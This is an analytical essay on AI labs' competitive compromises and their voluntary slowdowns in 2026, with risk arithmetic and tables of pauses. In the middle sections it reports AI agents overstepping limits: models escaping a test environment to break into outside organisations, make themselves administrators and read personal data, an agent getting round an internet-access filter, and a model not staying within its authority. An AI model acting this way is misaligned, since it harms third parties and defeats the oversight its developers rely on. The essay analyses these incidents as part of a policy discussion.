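The argument is strongest when one company's action replaces another's. If the Pentagon will buy surveillance software from exactly one supplier, a careful supplier that wins the contract keeps a careless one out. Much of what labs do doesn't displace a competitor. Anthropic's decision to take Qatari money didn't prevent anyone else from raising money in the Gulf, and OpenAI already had an investor from Abu Dhabi. A lab that weakens its security standard doesn't displace a rival with weaker security either, so there are then two companies that are easier to steal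 from.

In these cases, a lab can defend a compromise only indirectly, by arguing that it helps the lab stay at the frontier, where it can do good. But this reasoning can justify almost anything that helps a lab keep up. A lab that wants a limit has to say which compromises it wouldn't make even if refusing meant falling behind.

One possible rule permits any step that a rival would take. The least careful competitor then sets the limit, and the lab has to guess what that competitor would do. Suppose a shortcut in testing raises the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points when one lab takes it, and by another 0.2 if a second lab follows. A lab that is 80 per cent sure its rival will take the shortcut anyway adds, on average,

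*0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.56 points*

by taking it too. The rule treats this as nothing, because the rival would probably have done the same. If the rival is reasoning in the same way, both labs may take a shortcut that neither would have taken alone.

This rule also fits poorly with the Race to the Top, which assumes that rivals respond to what Anthropic does and so suggests that they would follow its bad examples as well as its good ones. Suppose the lab's restraint would lower the chance of its rival taking the shortcut from 80 to 50 per cent. The total risk from the shortcut would be 1 point if the lab held back and 2.16 points if it didn't. The lab's decision to take the shortcut would therefore add 1.16 points, about twice as much as before.

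### How small steps add up

A stricter rule permits only steps that add little harm. How much safer this is depends on what the lab compares itself with. If it counts only the harm beyond what a rival would cause anyway, even a terrible step can count as adding little, and the rule becomes almost the same as the first one. Anthropic's escape clause used this kind of comparison.

A lab doesn't solve the problem by comparing itself with its rivals as they are now, because the rivals move too. Suppose two labs take turns, and each lets itself be 10 per cent more dangerous than the other. If the first starts with a 1 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, the risk after 20 turns is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7 per cent, even though neither lab ever exceeded its rival's risk by more than a tenth. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2023 for refusing to judge its models against other companies'.

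Small steps can also add up even when each lab measures its own harm correctly. The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. If every bandit steals one bowl, each has harmed someone. If every bandit instead takes one bean from each bowl, no bandit makes a difference that any villager would notice, but the villagers still go without lunch.

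For a lab, the equivalent of a bean might be a decision that carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the risks are independent, 20 such decisions carry a combined chance of

*1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18 per cent*

and if three labs make 20 each, the chance is about 45 per cent. A lab could prevent its own share of this by setting a limit on the total. With a limit of 5 per cent, it could take five steps of this size and would then have to stop, or make some of its earlier decisions safer.

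| The step | Allowed if a rival would do it? | Allowed if it adds little harm? | With a limit on the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take investment from a Gulf state | Yes, rivals already had | Yes, if the investor gains no influence | Yes, but any influence counts |
| Exempt some insiders from a security standard | Yes, if a rival's security is weaker | Perhaps, depending on how many people it covers | Yes, until the gaps add up |
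| Release a model ahead of the frontier | Yes, if a rival is about to | Only if it is slightly ahead | Yes, until the limit |
| Supply AI for mass surveillance | Yes, if a rival would | No, unless it counts only the harm beyond a rival's | Probably not |

A limit on total added risk works only if someone keeps a record of each addition, and a lab could easily underestimate each one. Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to such a record, but there is no limit on the total. The company's changes around the launch of Opus 4 show how hard such a record would be to keep. Nobody has estimated how much risk the insider exemption added, and Anthropic would probably have recorded it as close to zero.

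Anthropic made no such calculation in public during its dispute with the Pentagon. It ruled out two uses of Claude and held to that when it became expensive. The pause rule in its first policy was the same kind of fixed limit, but Anthropic gave it up in February 2026 because of its rivals. Three days later, it was still refusing Hegseth. Anthropic probably thought it could stay at the frontier without the Pentagon as a customer, but not if it paused alone.

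## What happened when labs slowed down on their own in 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI each slowed down several times in 2026, though no law or agreement required it. These episodes are the best test so far of the claim that a lab that stops alone loses its place to a rival. The test is mild because neither company stopped all its work on frontier models and most of the stoppages lasted only weeks.

The table leaves out the nearly three weeks in June when the American government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models, since the company didn't choose that.

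| When | What the lab did | Reason it gave | How long | What continued | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic kept Claude Mythos off general release | The model was too good at hacking | About four months | Releases of other Claude models | Anyone could see it wasn't on sale, but only Anthropic knew when it was ready |
| August | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Work that met stricter controls | Outsiders relied on OpenAI |
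| August | Anthropic paused riskier training and some hacking tests | Claude had broken into outside organisations | Several weeks | Other training | Outsiders relied mostly on Anthropic |
| From 20 September | OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent had got round limits on its internet access | No end date given | Work on less capable models | Outsiders relied on OpenAI |
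| 28 September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authority | No end date given | GPT-6 Astra stayed available | Anyone could see that it hadn't come out |
| Autumn | Anthropic held back some launches and delayed one model's full internal use | Detecting misuse, and more testing | Until its tools improve | Updates to Mythos and Fable | Nobody outside knew the original plans |
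| November to January | Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | Security and alignment | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research, and product releases | Nobody outside knew the original date |
| From 30 November | Anthropic began waiting before using a new model to build the next | Keeping people in control of self-improvement | 14 days for each model | Safety, security and alignment work | Anthropic announced no outside check |

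### What stopped and what didn't

Of these decisions, keeping Mythos off the market probably required the biggest sacrifice. In an October post on X, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to the newsletter Tech Trenches. The newsletter also reports that an unauthorised group got into Mythos the day Anthropic announced it in April, so holding the model back didn't keep it entirely out of the wrong hands.

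OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding the behaviour they want. Axios reported on 18 August that the company had stopped the part of this training that prepares its latest models for release. In its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had also held its largest planned run until 28 August. Greg Brockman said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint" and put the engineers to work on its defences, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days after the largest run restarted.

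Accounts of the September pause differ on its cause. The Press Trust of India traced it to a training run in which an agent got past a filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Both could have contributed. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra days after the pause, when its own researchers raised concerns.

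Anthropic's August pause also came after break-ins. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company told investors that an error during tests with an outside partner had left the testing environment connected to the internet. Four models reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. One, working on an impossible task, found a stored password, made itself an administrator on another organisation's system and read someone's personal data. Anthropic said it found no sign that the models had tried to evade human oversight.

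Anthropic had disclosed the delay to pretraining before Amodei's essay, in its S-1 filing on 26 October. It had put off a run that hadn't begun, but some headlines then said it had halted training. thezvi read the filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, though the delay disclosed there was a small slowdown of that kind.

Outsiders couldn't confirm much of this. Researchers from METR were inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so they may have seen some of the summer pause and the planning for the later delay, but the work they published was an estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Tech Trenches stresses that only Anthropic knows the dates, but still believes that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

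### How much time did the delays buy?

The AI Futures Project models how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. The group runs the model with and without a restriction and compares the dates at which AI reaches certain abilities. Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay holds back dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or one to two hours for each day of delay.

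The estimate is so low because Anthropic's research continues, and a run that starts in January can use any better methods its staff find in November and December. According to a Russian news report, Amodei says in a note to his essay that smaller-scale work will recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

He and Lifland may both be right, because they are measuring different things. Anthropic could lose almost six weeks of sales by launching its next model late, while barely delaying the date when AI becomes dangerous.

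The 14-day wait is more effective. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would also delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. In each case, a day of waiting delays the first milestone by roughly a day and the second by nearly two.

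While a lab waits to use a new model, it keeps working with the previous one, so it loses only the extra speed the new model would have given it. If each new model made research 20 per cent faster, a lab would lose 2.8 days of work at the old speed during a 14-day wait, or 14 days over five generations. If each made research 40 per cent faster, the loss would double. The wait therefore hardly matters while AI is a minor help to researchers, but it matters more as AI does more of the research.

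All of these figures are medians from wide ranges, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. For the longer waiting period, the group generously assumed that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's own rule covers only models that advance the frontier, and Amodei calls it an experiment. If the company dropped the rule after one or two models, it would have very little effect.

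The estimates also don't show how much later dangerous AI would arrive worldwide. If a rival is a month behind Anthropic and doesn't wait, Anthropic can delay the first such system by at most a month, however long it waits.

METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, which makes the delays look smaller still. If Anthropic kept up the doubled pace for a year but stopped completely for six weeks of it, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as in a year at the old pace. It would have to stop for 26 weeks to bring the total back down to the old level, or between 12 and about 35 weeks across METR's range.

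METR thinks around 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. If so, Anthropic would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as a year ago without that help, and a rule on using AI for research addresses the main cause of the speed-up. But during a 14-day wait, researchers could use a slightly older model and would keep most of the gain. METR's estimate is uncertain because it found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative.

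The slowdown was also meant to improve security. According to Mathur, Anthropic set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, which should make their weights harder to steal, and began replacing outside software with its own. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. If this work stops a thief from copying a frontier model, it could preserve much more than a few days of the American lead over China, a benefit that the estimate of two to three days doesn't include.

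### What did the delays cost?

Anthropic told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. The warning is plausible in general terms. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that new models drive the company's usage and revenue, and that Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) adds that a frontier training run can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars.

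Anthropic put no figure on the cost of the delay in its prospectus. A prospectus is a poor guide to the size of a cost, because companies list almost anything that could go wrong so that shareholders can't later complain. In his essay, Amodei wrote of "costly delays" to launches inside and outside the company, according to Scripps News, but he gave no figure either.

Sales figures aren't enough to work out what the August pause cost Anthropic. The company's revenue rose 45 per cent in the third quarter, which included the pause. That is a slowdown by Anthropic's standards, according to thezvi, who has other explanations for it, including customers' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of GPT-6 Astra.

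Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November and closed at $106.45, WPXI reported, but there are good reasons not to treat the rise as evidence that investors welcomed the delay.

MSCI, which compiles share indexes that many funds copy, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, so those funds had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay. Tech Trenches, which noticed this, says the shares were up only about 7 per cent in the morning.

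The share price had also been swinging sharply for days. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They rose by more than a third on the first day of trading and had fallen to $73.85 by 25 November, according to the same Russian report. By the last close before the essay they had risen about 24 per cent to $91.88, a bigger jump than the one on the day of the essay.

The delay had been public since October, so investors may have been reacting to what was new in the essay, including the 14-day wait and Amodei's proposals for legislation. The share price alone isn't enough to tell which they were reacting to. If investors did welcome the delay, it was a weaker signal of sincerity than it looked, because a costly signal is informative only if the lab actually bears a cost.

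thezvi reads Anthropic's S-1 as saying that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A 14-day wait barely interferes with that plan, but a much longer one would, so Anthropic's willingness to accept the short wait is weak evidence that it would accept a long one alone.

### Did rivals slow down, catch up or overtake?

Two leading labs slowed down when doing so might have given their rivals an advantage. Some analysts told Wang and Soni that no leading lab would do this, which is wrong if taken literally. It is harder to say whether the rivals then took the advantage.

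OpenAI's September pause is the clearest case for the labs' prediction that rivals will overtake a lab that pauses alone. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that set off the pause, and by late October thezvi thought it was clearly the best model available. He expected it to stay ahead at least until OpenAI released its next models. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic, the rival that overtook OpenAI, itself argues that lone pauses put less careful developers in front.

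Anthropic must have trained Opus 5.5 well before 20 September, so it couldn't have built the model in response to the pause. Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, describe the release as an attempt to keep pace with GPT-6 Astra. The release also came ten days after Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. He had asked for a slower pace, not a halt to releases, so the release didn't strictly contradict his call, but an outsider would struggle to see any difference in Anthropic's conduct.

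OpenAI says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost", according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Its August pause seems to have hurt its competitive position much less, because GPT-6 Astra came out almost as soon as the training restarted.

Google didn't slow its releases for OpenAI's pause or for the delay Anthropic disclosed in October. Freedom Bunker reports that Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the last of which, by Google's account, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google employee, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Like Opus 5.5, the Gemini models must have been in preparation for some time, so their release doesn't show that Google sped up because of the pause or the delay.

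Meta came closer to matching another lab's slowdown, though it didn't join one. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat. In early November, *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, an ANI story in The Tribune, cited a Washington Post finding that the leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had continued to release advanced models despite the public calls to slow down.

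Anthropic's 2022 decision not to release the first Claude is an older example. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and set off the race Amodei had hoped not to trigger. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars. Amodei said he suspected it had been right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". OpenAI wasn't reacting to Anthropic then either. In each of these cases, the rivals carried on with their own plans, and that alone reduced the cautious lab's lead.

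Labs changed their public statements more than their release schedules. On 14 September Altman wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to give the public more confidence in its work. Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that he also described a new practice of writing a safety case before any large reinforcement learning run that OpenAI expects to make a model much more capable. He added that pacing doesn't mean stopping, which is essentially Amodei's position.

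On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published their own statement. They want limits on how far AI may surpass people, and proof of adequate safeguards before a lab passes each new capability threshold. They also promised to keep publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures, although rivals could learn from them. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same.

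OpenAI's statement is a limited response, since the company didn't announce a delay to match Anthropic's. Tech Trenches notes that it contains no number, date or enforcement body. OpenAI also complains in the statement that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, which may help explain why rivals don't match each other's slowdowns.

It is too early to know how rivals will respond to the 30 November announcement. A frontier model takes months to plan and train, so any change of course at Google or OpenAI would not show up until well into 2027.

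### Stopping after an incident

Most of the slowdowns came after a problem had become public or was about to, so they are weak evidence of what a lab would do if it had promised to pause.

A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers has ordinary reasons to stop. It has to find the fault, reassure customers and limit its legal exposure, and it would probably do so even if its leaders didn't care about catastrophic risk. Suppose 95 per cent of sincere labs would pause some training after such an attack, and 80 per cent of insincere ones would too. An observer who was 50 per cent confident that a lab was sincere would become only 54 per cent confident after seeing it pause. If 40 per cent of sincere labs and 20 per cent of insincere ones would delay a model without any incident, seeing such a delay would raise the same observer's confidence from 50 to 67 per cent. These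 numbers are invented, but a delay without an incident does seem to be stronger evidence of sincerity than a pause after one.

Pausing isn't quite automatic, though, and OpenAI and Anthropic did more than they had to. Google disclosed only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test of its hacking abilities. A month later the new Gemini models began to appear. Google doesn't seem to have said that it paused any training over this.

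A promise to pause is also meant for a different situation, in which a test shows that a model could do serious harm, but no harm has happened yet and customers and investors see no reason to stop. OpenAI could learn from a small disaster, the attack on Hugging Face, but a lab whose model can help design a biological weapon may not get a small disaster first.

One of OpenAI's steps came closer to keeping a written commitment. Reuters reported that on 7 August, before Astra's release, the company said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the level at which its policy calls for a halt, and that it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. But the attack had happened only weeks earlier, so outsiders can't tell how much of the caution came from the policy and how much from the attack.

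The Mythos decision and the pretraining delay are better evidence about Anthropic. It held Mythos back because of what the model could do, and Amodei says neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay. Even this evidence is mixed, since better security also helps the business. Zvi adds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

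Neither decision had an end point that anyone else could enforce. If Amodei extends the pretraining delay beyond January while Google and OpenAI are still releasing models, and no new incident has prompted it, that would be stronger evidence than any of the pauses in 2026.
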